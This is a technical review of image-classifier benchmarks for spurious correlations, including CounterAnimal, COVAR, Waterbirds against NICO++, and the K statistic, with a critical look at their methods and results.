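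An analysis in the 2022 Salient ImageNet paper supports the same conclusion. Singla and colleagues compared images that their adversarially trained network had wrongly assigned to a class with images it had correctly assigned to that class. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. For example, the network labeled a picture of a fireboat "airship", apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and spurious features seemed to help the network recognize real members of the class.

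To measure harmful reliance, Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes, all showing the spurious feature without the object. A model's score on the hummingbird class, for example, is the chance that it gives "hummingbird" a higher probability for a random test image of a hummingbird than for a random Spurious ImageNet photograph of a feeder. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

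A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 0.851. The deeper ResNet-101 scored 0.748, although its ImageNet accuracy was 1.6 points higher. ConvNeXt-L rose from 0.803 to 0.910 when it was first pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with many more classes. Some of the extra classes, such as bird feeders and flags, are spurious features in ImageNet, so pretraining may have taught the model to treat them as separate objects.

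These scores don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because the dataset includes only photographs that at least two of four chosen classifiers had already mistaken for the class. The dataset may also be somewhat harder for models that resemble those four.

Researchers have since used the same 100 classes to test language models that accept images. *SpurLens* (2025) had GPT-4 suggest 32 possible spurious features for each class and measured how much accuracy depended on each one. For American alligators, the largest accuracy gap was 17.3 points for GPT-4o mini, linked to water, and 24.7 points for Llama 3.2, linked to lily pads. Chance probably inflates these figures because each is the largest of 32. However, the method needs neither noise nor masks, and it works on models whose neurons researchers can't inspect.

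## CounterAnimal: natural photographs sorted by background

CounterAnimal consists of ordinary photographs of animals, with no pasted objects, added noise or staged scenes. Wang, Lin and colleagues built it for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) to find spurious correlations that CLIP learns from web data. They argued that most robustness tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet models and may miss CLIP's. CLIP does well on several of these tests, and *From What to How* (2025) reports that it resists spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do.

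### How the researchers sorted the photographs

They built the dataset in this order:

1. Take animal names from ImageNet's classes and download the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. Remove photographs with a wrong label, damaged pixels, several kinds of animal, or an animal that is mostly hidden or too small.
3. Label each background by hand as one of 14 types, such as water, snow, grass, sky, tree or human, and drop the unclear cases.
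4. Run one CLIP model on the photographs and compare its accuracy across the backgrounds of each animal. Keep the animal if accuracy varies by more than 5 points. The background with the highest accuracy becomes the "easy" group and the one with the lowest becomes the "hard" group.

CounterAnimal contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals. The sorting model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It recognized 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees.

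An earlier version of the dataset called the two groups "common" and "counter", but step 4 sorts backgrounds by CLIP's accuracy, not by how common they are. To check whether the easy backgrounds are also the more common ones, the researchers counted the backgrounds in the top 100 search results for each animal in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. The easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals they list, so "uncommon" is a fair description of most hard backgrounds. The hard one was more frequent for seven, including the arctic fox, with 26 pictures on grass and 23 on snow. Some counts are tiny, such as one flamingo in water and none in the sky.

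### The gaps for CLIP and ImageNet models

Each model chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, and its score is the average of its accuracies on the 45 animals. In a name like ViT-B/32, "B" is the size of the vision transformer (B, L or H, from smallest to largest) and "32" is the width of its image patches in pixels. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are sets of about 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs, while DataComp-1B and DFN-5B are more strictly filtered. The first row shows the model used to sort the photographs.

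| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's own | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, larger images | DFN-5B | 90.2 | 83.7 | 6.6 |
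| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

All 28 CLIP models in the paper did worse on the hard group, by 17.1 points on average. So did all 15 ImageNet models, by 14.0 points on average. The dataset's project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, describes ImageNet models as more robust than CLIP.

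That is too simple, even before we consider how the images were chosen. The CLIP model in the sixth row beats every ImageNet model on both groups and has a smaller gap. Models with similar accuracy on the easy group also tend to be close on the hard one. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scores 73.1% on the easy group and 56.6% on the hard one, about the same as VGG-11, an old ImageNet network that scores 73.4% and 56.1%. In other pairs, the ImageNet model is ahead by a few points. ImageNet models also have an advantage because they were trained on exactly these labels.

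Larger CLIP models had smaller gaps. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the gap fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest. Increasing the training data fivefold, from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, helped less, lowering the gap by 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Improving data quality had a larger effect than adding data, as ViT-L/14 had a gap 6.6 points smaller when trained on DataComp-1B than on LAION-2B, although DataComp-1B has fewer pairs. Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models and better data reduce reliance on spurious features, but that more data alone does not. The amount of data may still matter for smaller sets. A ViT-B/16 trained on 140 million pairs from DataComp had a gap of 21.7 points, compared with 16.1 for the full set, though its training was also shorter.

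MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, which connect an image encoder to a language model, also did worse on the hard photographs than on the easy ones, by 8.3 and 10.0 points, with only 20 possible labels per picture. But neither model recognized even half of the animals in the easy photographs.

### Whether choosing CLIP's failures biases the comparison

Choosing test images by one model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each lose 20 points of accuracy on unusual backgrounds for half of all animals and none for the other half, and that A's half is unrelated to B's. On a test built from the animals where A loses accuracy, A has a gap of 20 points and B has an average gap of 10. Choosing by B's failures would reverse the result, even though the two models rely on backgrounds equally.

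Wang and colleagues ran almost this experiment. They repeated the procedure with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the sorting model, and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The averages below come from the scores in their paper:

| Models | Average gap on CounterAnimal (sorted by CLIP) | Average gap on CounterAnimal-I (sorted by ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 CLIP models | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| 15 ImageNet models | 14.0 | 21.9 |

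When ResNet-50 did the sorting, the order reversed. Its gap rose from 15.4 to 27.7 points, and the gap for the CLIP model that did the original sorting fell from 30.2 to 19.7. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of model learn different spurious features from different training data. That may well be right, but a reversal would also occur if the models had different weaknesses, whether or not backgrounds caused them. In either case, CounterAnimal shows that CLIP isn't immune to misleading backgrounds, but not whether CLIP or ImageNet models rely more on backgrounds in general.

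The backgrounds suggest that the models agree more than the averages imply. For nine animals, the paper lists the easy and hard backgrounds identified using CLIP and using ResNet-50. The easy background was the same for eight of the animals, but the hard background differed for seven. For ostriches, both models did best on open ground, while CLIP did worst on water and ResNet-50 on rock. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since an animal may have several hard backgrounds with similar accuracies.

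The bias also affects comparisons between CLIP models. The sorter has the largest gap of all 28, and Wang and colleagues sensibly left out its architecture and its training data when they studied scale. The selection also depends on wording. When they replaced "A photo of" plus the label with an average over 80 phrasings, the sorter's gap fell by 6.7 points, compared with 3.4 and 4.0 for the same architecture trained on OpenAI's data and on LAION-2B. For some animals, the effect disappears in other models. For example, a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data was 9.3 points *better* on beavers in the hard group.

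Building the correlation into the training images, as Waterbirds does, allows a fairer comparison between CLIP's training and ordinary training. Wang and colleagues put objects from nine classes on coloured backgrounds, matching each class to one colour in 80% of its training images. They then fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 with either CLIP's own image-text objective or ordinary labels. When the test images paired classes and colours differently, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 21.0% under CLIP's objective and from 94.8% to 1.3% under ordinary training. When the training text also named the colour, CLIP's objective lost its advantage, and accuracy fell from 97.1% to 1.7%. Training on text doesn't seem to prevent a model from learning a strong spurious correlation.

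### Removing the background

If the background causes the gap, removing the background should close it. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* tests this with a method called OCCAM. A separate network divides the picture into objects, and the method crops each one out, enlarges it and paints everything around it grey. The method then selects the cut-out for which CLIP gives the true label the highest probability, and uses CLIP's classification of that cut-out.

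OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 had a gap of 15.0 points on the original pictures and 8.5 on the cut-outs. The gap barely changed for two other models, staying at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. In a test of AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the object's outline as extra input, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but this is weaker evidence because its input still includes the background.

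Using the true label to choose the cut-out could distort the results. If the method picked a patch of snow for a polar bear, the test would include the background again. This seems to be rare, since the method chose something other than the bird in five of 100 Waterbirds images checked. Choosing the cut-out without the label also left a gap of 8.8 points on CounterAnimal, close to the original 8.5.

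Some of the hard photographs are probably hard because the animal itself looks different. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are white in winter and mostly brown in summer, so a picture on grass shows a different coat as well as a different background. Vultures fly in the sky and perch in trees, so their pose changes with the background. Replacing the background with grey removes neither difference. As with the wildlife-camera pictures, cropping also enlarges the animals, so the 6.5-point improvement doesn't measure reliance on the background alone.

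Still, the OCCAM results fit the finding on data quality. On the original pictures, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had a larger gap than the one trained on DataComp. Without backgrounds, both gaps were between about 8 and 10 points. The extra gap in OpenAI's model therefore seems to come from backgrounds, and better training data may have reduced their effect.

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) still uses CounterAnimal to test for background bias, as one of its datasets for evaluating methods that erase an unwanted concept from a model's representation of an image. Even a perfect method should leave part of the gap if the animals themselves are harder to recognize.

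### Tracing errors to the animal or the background

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked at where individual errors come from. They grouped the image patches into seven clusters by content, blocked CLIP's attention to one cluster at a time, and measured how much the image's similarity to a label fell. For each wrong prediction, this gave a heatmap of the areas that supported the wrong label. They called the error background-driven if the heatmap mainly overlapped the background. For the other errors, GPT-4o judged from the class names alone whether the true and predicted classes look alike.

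A CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Backgrounds caused nearly the same share of the errors in both groups, 6.23% for the easy photographs and 7.26% for the hard ones. In about 60% of all errors, the model confused similar classes, such as labelling a jaguar "cheetah". Agarwal and colleagues concluded that accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on backgrounds.

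Background-driven errors made up the same share of all errors in both groups, but they rose from 2.0% of the easy photographs to 3.4% of the hard ones because the hard ones had more errors overall. This increase explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap, so if the method is right, backgrounds account for very little of it.

This is doubtful, because a heatmap shows what supports the predicted label, not why that label beat the correct one. Suppose a jaguar's coat adds 10 points to the score for "jaguar" and 9.8 to the score for "cheetah", while the grass adds 0.5 points to "cheetah" only. The model answers "cheetah", by 10.3 to 10. The heatmap highlights the animal because it supplies 95% of the winning score, but without the grass the model would have answered correctly.

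The method also misses errors caused by the loss of a helpful background. In one of their own examples, CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, from the surrounding water. If the same bird stands on dry ground, CLIP has only the bird to go on and may confuse it with a similar species. The heatmap would then cover the bird, and the error would count as a confusion between similar classes, even though it is the kind of failure expected from a model that relies on a spurious correlation.

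The result also depends on where the method blocks attention. The 2025 paper describes blocking a cluster in every layer of the network, but the supplement to the conference version, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), describes blocking it only in the last layer. By then, the patches on the animal already contain information from the background, so blocking the background patches wouldn't remove all of its influence. The estimate also varies greatly between methods. On misclassified Waterbirds images, the supplement reports an average background share of 16% with the paper's method and 4% with an older one.

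OCCAM is the more direct test because it changes the picture and checks whether the model's answer changes. It removed more than 40% of the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, compared with about a tenth attributed to backgrounds using heatmaps for ViT-B/16. These figures come from different models, and cropping also helps in other ways, but the share of the gap due to backgrounds in these older CLIP models is probably somewhere between the two.

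### COVAR and generated backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues built a replacement, COVAR, that varies one factor at a time. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes, including vehicles and furniture as well as animals. They then used Emu2, an image-editing model, to place each object in 20 settings, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track, instructing it to change only the background. They also made 11 altered copies of each of the resulting 33,000 images, for example by shrinking the object, changing the viewpoint or flipping the image, which brought the total to 396,000.

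CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy was an average of 23.78 points lower with the new backgrounds than on the original pictures. It fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

We can also use these figures to test the heatmaps. If Emu2 changed only the background, the new backgrounds caused the entire 23.78-point fall. But the heatmaps attribute only 15.6% of the model's errors on these images to the background. Those errors cover 7.5% of the images, which is less than a third of the fall. Either the heatmaps miss most of the backgrounds' effect, or the editing also damaged the objects.

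Forty-one people rated how well the edited images preserved the object, and the average score was 4.86 out of 5. Serious damage to the objects is therefore unlikely, but a person could easily miss a small change in a lizard's scales that matters for telling similar species apart. Emu2 could also add a train when asked for a railway track. Xiao and colleagues avoided neural networks when filling the holes in ImageNet-9's backgrounds because of this kind of risk. A control set in which Emu2 repaints each object's *usual* background, similar to their Mixed-Same set, would help separate these errors from the effect of the background.

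Shrinking the object had the largest effect. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the background-driven share of its errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. In some copies, the object is an eighth of its original width, so it spans at most 28 pixels of a 224-pixel image, or less than two of the model's patches. The model may rely on the background because so little detail of the object remains.

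Across 18 CLIP models, COVAR supports the findings on model size and data quality less strongly than CounterAnimal does. Among models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy on COVAR's new backgrounds was 59.7% for ViT-L/14 and only 61.6% for ViT-bigG/14. On CounterAnimal's hard photographs, the same two models scored 66.3% and 77.0%. Training ViT-L/14 on DataComp instead of LAION-2B raised its COVAR accuracy by 2.5 points, while training it on DFN-2B, another filtered set, lowered it by 0.6 points. Some of the large improvements on CounterAnimal may therefore reflect better recognition of animal species rather than less reliance on backgrounds.

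## Waterbirds against NICO++: the same training methods in different orders

The simplest way to find out whether two benchmarks agree is to run the same training methods on both. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with 20 methods on 12 datasets, a collection called SubpopBench. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then used the best one to train three times with different random seeds. The main score is worst-group accuracy.

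Besides Waterbirds, three of the image datasets matter here:

- In CelebA, the dataset of celebrity faces, the class is hair colour (blond or not) and the spurious feature is gender.
- MetaShift contains cats, mostly photographed indoors, and dogs, mostly photographed outdoors.
- NICO++ contains 60 kinds of objects, plants and animals in six contexts: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water.

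Bell and colleagues compared the published scores and found that the best method on Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting (DFR), was the second worst on NICO++. The scores on the two datasets were also negatively correlated. The table shows the scores of seven of the methods in percent, with the variation over three runs. All seven methods could use group labels in training.

| Method | What it does | Waterbirds | NICO++ |
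|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Refits the last layer on balanced validation images | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 23.7 ± 0.7 |
| LISA | Trains on blends of images from different groups or classes | 88.7 ± 0.6 | 42.7 ± 2.2 |
| ReWeight | Gives images from small groups more weight | 86.9 ± 0.7 | 41.9 ± 1.6 |
| CRT | Refits the last layer on balanced samples | 79.7 ± 0.3 | 43.3 ± 2.7 |
| Group DRO | Minimizes the loss of the worst group | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 37.8 ± 1.8 |
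| ReWeightCRT | Refits the last layer with weights instead of balanced samples | 78.4 ± 0.1 | 23.3 ± 1.4 |
| ERM | Minimizes the average loss | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 37.6 ± 2.0 |

The negative correlation is weak and depends on one method, DFR. It is about −0.15 across the 19 methods in the published table, but +0.18 without DFR. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme scores, is +0.16 even with DFR included. With so few methods, none of these figures is clearly different from zero. The two benchmarks therefore order the methods almost independently, although LISA came second on Waterbirds and tied for second on NICO++. A ranking from only one of them is a poor basis for choosing a method.

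One unusual score also lowers the correlation between results on Waterbirds and CelebA, which Bell and colleagues describe as only mild. The correlation is 0.38 across all 19 methods, but 0.70 without MMD, a method that tries to give the features of different groups the same distribution. MMD did well on Waterbirds but reached only 24.4% on CelebA.

### Why DFR does badly on NICO++

DFR's low score on NICO++ is probably due more to a shortage of images than to spurious features. Its average accuracy there was 75.6%, compared with 84.5% for ERM, so it was worse at recognizing objects in general. NICO++ has 360 combinations of class and context, with at most 25 validation images each. DFR therefore fit a last layer for 60 classes on fewer than 150 images per class, while the training set has about 1,000 per class. On Waterbirds it had about 1,200 images for two classes. Refitting the last layer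 is not the problem in itself, since CRT also does this and had the highest score on NICO++.

DFR does much better on NICO++ without group labels in training. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiments without these labels, methods that normally balance groups balanced classes instead, and DFR scored 39.3%, second to ERM. When the validation set had no group labels either, DFR scored 38.0% and came first. It also came first on Waterbirds in both settings. The reversal between the two benchmarks therefore appears only when DFR can balance groups, perhaps because balancing 360 small groups meant discarding more images than balancing 60 classes.

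The NICO++ scores are also imprecise. Each group has at most 50 test images, and the score is the lowest of 360 group accuracies, so bad luck in one group can determine it. Some groups must have fewer than 50 images, because in the setting without group labels, ReWeight scored exactly 25.0% in all three runs and CRT exactly 33.3%, and neither score is possible with 50.

### Two different kinds of difficulty

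Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which training data can put a group at a disadvantage: an attribute, such as the background, may be correlated with the class; one value of the attribute may be rare; one class may be rare; or groups in the test set may be missing from the training set. They list Waterbirds under the first three and NICO++ under the last three, so they do not count the first, spurious correlation, as a problem in NICO++.

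The correlation between attribute and class, measured as normalized mutual information, is 0.67 for Waterbirds and 0.04 for NICO++. A value of 0 means the attribute carries no information about the class, and 1 means it determines the class. The low value for NICO++ fits the dataset's original purpose. *NICO++* (2022) presents the dataset as a benchmark for domain generalization, which means performing well in kinds of scenes absent from training, and uses the same contexts for every class.

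The missing groups come from the way SubpopBench divides the images. If a combination, such as one kind of animal on rock, has fewer than 75 images, all of them go into the validation and test sets. A method that gives small groups more weight can't help a group with no training images.

The results across datasets fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training of the last layer with training it on balanced data. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets where the main problem was spurious correlation and by 11.9 points where it was class imbalance. It made no difference where an attribute value was rare, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where groups were missing. A method like DFR should therefore look better on Waterbirds than on NICO++.

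Related work suggests that NICO++ is not an isolated case. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* observes that ERM often has the highest accuracy on popular benchmarks of this kind, and attributes this to test sets that do not change spurious correlations in a way that harms the model. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that pooling very different test images can hide such harm. Both papers study how accuracy on familiar data relates to accuracy on new data, so they bear on the choice of benchmark rather than on the ranking of DFR.

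### The rerun has different winners

Bell and colleagues also ran the training themselves, and the winners changed. LISA scored highest on Waterbirds, at 87.0%, so DFR must have scored at least four points below its published 91.0%. Focal, which gives more weight to images that are hard for the model to classify, scored highest on NICO++. It had tied for 15th place in the published scores.

The two groups chose settings differently, which may explain part of this. For the scores in the table above, Yang and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy on the *test* set, to show the best each method could achieve. Bell and colleagues selected them on the validation set, as a user would have to.

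Group DRO's score on Waterbirds, like ERM's, varies between research groups. It was originally 91.4%, but was 84.8% in the rerun and 78.6% in SubpopBench. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between methods ranked next to each other, so benchmarks would disagree somewhat even if they measured the same thing.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet:

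1. **ERM failure.** Ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. **Convergent validity.** The benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

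For the third requirement, Bell and colleagues consider two benchmarks similar if spurious correlation makes both tasks harder to the same degree. That degree should depend on how often the attribute and the class occur together, how easily the model can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the class. Mutual information measures only the first of these. If the backgrounds were replaced with pure noise and the group labels stayed the same, the mutual information would not change, even though the model could no longer use the background.

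### The statistic K

To include all three factors, Bell and colleagues train the same network twice and compare the results on the worst group:

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ].

X stands for the test images in the worst group and Y for their correct labels. M_ERM is the model from ordinary training. M_RW is the model from reweighted training, in which each image's weight is inversely proportional to the size of its group, so relying on the spurious feature raises the training loss more than it does in ordinary training. P(Y | X, M) is the probability that model M assigns to the correct labels.

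Suppose the worst group consists of two waterbirds on land. The ERM model gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 for one bird and 0.4 for the other, and the reweighted model gives 0.8 and 0.6. The probability of getting both labels right is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the ERM model and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the reweighted model. The second is 6 times the first, and the natural logarithm of 6 is about 1.79, or 0.90 per image. K is positive because reweighting helped. It would be zero if both models gave the same probabilities and negative if reweighting made the correct labels less likely.

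The reported values are 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift, −0.01 for ImageNet-9 and −0.47 for NICO++. They are probably averages per image, because a product over hundreds of images would usually give much larger numbers. If so, reweighting made the correct label about 11 times as likely for a typical image in CelebA's worst group, almost 4 times as likely for Waterbirds, and about a third less likely for NICO++.

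CelebA has a higher K than Waterbirds even though its normalized mutual information is only 0.11, so the two measures differ. Bell and colleagues nevertheless think nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because it links hair colour to a binary gender label that an outside annotator assigned, which they argue reinforces harmful views of gender.

### Checks on K

The researchers tested K on datasets whose difficulty they could control. K rose as they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, K fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, which made the spurious feature less useful, and rose when they added noise to the birds, which made the core features less useful. A plain grey background had the same effect as a background of pure noise.

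They also built two new datasets. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with streets and farmland instead of water and forest, and its K is 1.32, the same as for Waterbirds. In the other, the task is to tell animals from plants, and the attribute is the region, Asia or Europe. A simple classifier could not tell the two regions apart, so a model should hardly be able to use the region, and K was only 0.22.

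K barely depends on the details of training. Using group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values (a correlation of 0.97), and changing the learning rate or batch size also had little effect. Wrong group labels are a bigger problem, since K became less sensitive to the spurious correlation as the researchers flipped more labels.

These checks support K as a measure of how much reweighting helps. It is less certain that K measures only the effect of spurious correlation. K uses probabilities instead of accuracy, so an ERM model that makes mistakes with high confidence raises K more than one that makes the same mistakes with low confidence. Reweighting can also help a group that is rare but unaffected by spurious correlation.

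K and the third requirement are not fully independent either. Bell and colleagues measure how quickly agreement between benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, but many of the methods they rank are forms of reweighting, resampling or group DRO. Reweighting beats ERM on datasets with a high K, so these methods should rank above ERM on any two such datasets. When K is close to zero, reweighting changes little, and small random differences affect the order more. Some of the agreement between benchmarks with similar K therefore follows from how K is defined.

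The table below lists the scores for the three requirements. In the last column, a higher number means that agreement falls faster as the difference in K grows.

| Benchmark | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Animals and plants | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
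| ImageNet-9 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest convergent validity, but the comparison includes a near copy of each, which probably raises both scores. Bell and colleagues also treat NICO++ as valid, although they say its low K suggests that spurious correlation is not the main source of difficulty. A benchmark can therefore meet the requirements without mainly testing reliance on spurious features. Waterbirds and NICO++ differ by 1.79 in K, so this theory predicts that they will disagree, and their disagreement does not mean that either benchmark is faulty.

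### The verdict on ImageNet-9

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-9 meets none of the three requirements, but their conclusion applies to SubpopBench's adaptation, which is very different from the original test. Yang and colleagues trained models on IN-9L, which has ordinary backgrounds, and tested them only on Mixed-Rand, which has random ones. They had no background labels, so they used the nine object classes as the groups. "Worst-group accuracy" is therefore the accuracy on the hardest class, such as fish or insects, whatever the background.

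This choice of groups forces K to be close to zero, even if the models rely entirely on backgrounds. The nine classes are the same size in the training set, so reweighting by class gives every image the same weight, which is the same as ordinary training. In the published results, the ERM and ReWeight rows for ImageNet-9 are identical in every column.

The choice also affects the other two requirements. Differences in accuracy between classes show that some objects are harder to recognize than others, which need not have anything to do with backgrounds. Methods that normally balance groups have nothing to balance, so they get similar scores.

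The figure of 0.65 for ERM failure is also hard to reconcile with the published scores. Yang and colleagues report that ERM averaged 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet-9, with 81.0% on the worst class. If the nine classes are equal in size, this implies a standard deviation across classes of at least 2.6 points in a typical run. Bell and colleagues describe their dataset as "IN-9L Original", so they may have measured the variation on images with their original backgrounds. A value of 2.6 would still be the lowest in the table, but it would be less extreme.

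Labelling the backgrounds would not have solved the problem. Pairing each object class with each background class would give 81 groups, but ordinary training photographs would fill only the nine in which the two match. Methods like group DRO and DFR need some mismatched images, and IN-9L has none.

Bell and colleagues show that ImageNet-9, in the form used by SubpopBench, is a poor way to rank mitigation methods. Their finding does not apply to the original background gap, because that gap is measured without groups. The original test can also distinguish models trained on different data, as it did when Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random backgrounds.

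### Choosing a method by the closest K

When benchmarks disagree, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating a new dataset's K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best there. They compared this advice with two simpler rules. Averaging over all benchmarks favours group DRO, while averaging over only the valid ones favours ReSample, which draws images from small groups more often.

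They tried the three rules on eight datasets, excluding each dataset from the search for its own closest benchmark. Three are new here: CheXpert (chest X-rays), CMNIST (coloured handwritten digits) and Dollar Street (household objects from different parts of the world). The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The margin, in points, compares the closest-benchmark rule with the better of the other two.

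| Dataset | Closest benchmark | Group DRO | ReSample | Method from the closest benchmark | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 (CBLoss) | +0.19 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 (ReWeight) | −0.26 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 (LISA) | −0.94 |
| CMNIST | Waterbirds | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 (LISA) | +0.10 |
| MetaShift | CMNIST | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 (LISA) | −7.69 |
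| NICO++ | MetaShift | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 (ReSample) | 0.00 |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 (ReWeight) | +1.11 |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 (Focal) | +0.44 |

Bell and colleagues count this as the best result on five of the eight datasets, but one of the five is a tie and the other four margins are between 0.10 and 1.11 points. Run-to-run variation could easily produce margins of this size. In SubpopBench, the variation on Waterbirds was 0.7 points for ReWeight and 1.2 for ReSample. On CelebA, where the margin was 0.19, the variation was 0.7 for both group DRO and CBLoss, a method that gives rare classes or groups more weight.

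The loss on MetaShift is much larger than any of the gains, so the closest-benchmark rule averages 71.8% accuracy over the eight datasets, while using ReSample every time gives 72.3%. This result may not be stable, because ReSample was only 1.5 points ahead of LISA on MetaShift in the published scores, and MetaShift has just 874 test images. MetaShift was also not very close to any benchmark. Its K is 0.62 from CMNIST's and 0.65 from NICO++'s, so a slightly different estimate could have led to another method.

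Citybirds should be the easiest case, since it is a copy of Waterbirds with the same K. LISA won on Waterbirds but scored 88.5% on Citybirds, below ReWeight's 90.5%. With the published Waterbirds scores, the rule would have led to DFR instead. The top methods' scores on Waterbirds are too close for the winner to be a reliable choice, even for a nearly identical task.

Applying the rule also requires group labels and two trained models, and by the time the user has these, they already know whether reweighting helps on the new dataset. Someone with enough labelled images to calculate K could use some of them to compare a few methods directly, without finding a similar benchmark.

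## Transformers, convolutional networks and CLIP: rankings that reverse between benchmarks

The type of network that relies least on spurious features also differs between benchmarks. On Waterbirds, vision transformers do better than convolutional networks after pretraining on a large dataset, but worse after pretraining on a smaller one. On ImageNet-9, the order depends on which convolutional network the transformers are compared with. On Salient ImageNet-1M, transformers score worse than convolutional networks, and CLIP's transformers score worst of all. These results date from 2021 and 2022. The largest recent test, from July 2026, covers only vision-language models like CLIP.

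### Waterbirds

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned both kinds of network on Waterbirds with ERM. Their convolutional networks came from BiT ("Big Transfer"), a family of enlarged ResNets in which "R50x3" means 50 layers, each three times the usual width. The networks had trained either on ImageNet-1k, which is the usual ImageNet, or on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images. The transformers were ViT models for ImageNet-21k and DeiT models for ImageNet-1k. DeiT has the same architecture as ViT, but its training relies on heavy augmentation, which means altering the training images at random. These are the worst-group accuracies in percent:

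| Network | Parameters (millions) | After ImageNet-21k | After ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 or DeiT-B/16 | 86 | 89.3 | 44.6 |
| ViT-S/16 or DeiT-S/16 | 22 | 85.5 | 46.7 |
| ViT-Ti/16 or DeiT-Ti/16 | 6 | 71.7 | 41.8 |
| BiT R50x3 | 211 | 80.5 | 60.3 |
| BiT R101x1 | 43 | 77.5 | 64.9 |
| BiT R50x1 | 24 | 75.1 | 63.5 |

The S-size transformers and BiT R50x1 have similar numbers of parameters. The transformer scores 10.4 points higher than BiT after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, but 16.8 points lower after pretraining on ImageNet-1k.

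The size of these gaps is uncertain because Waterbirds scores depend heavily on tuning. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from a well-tuned ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, the same score as ViT-S/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

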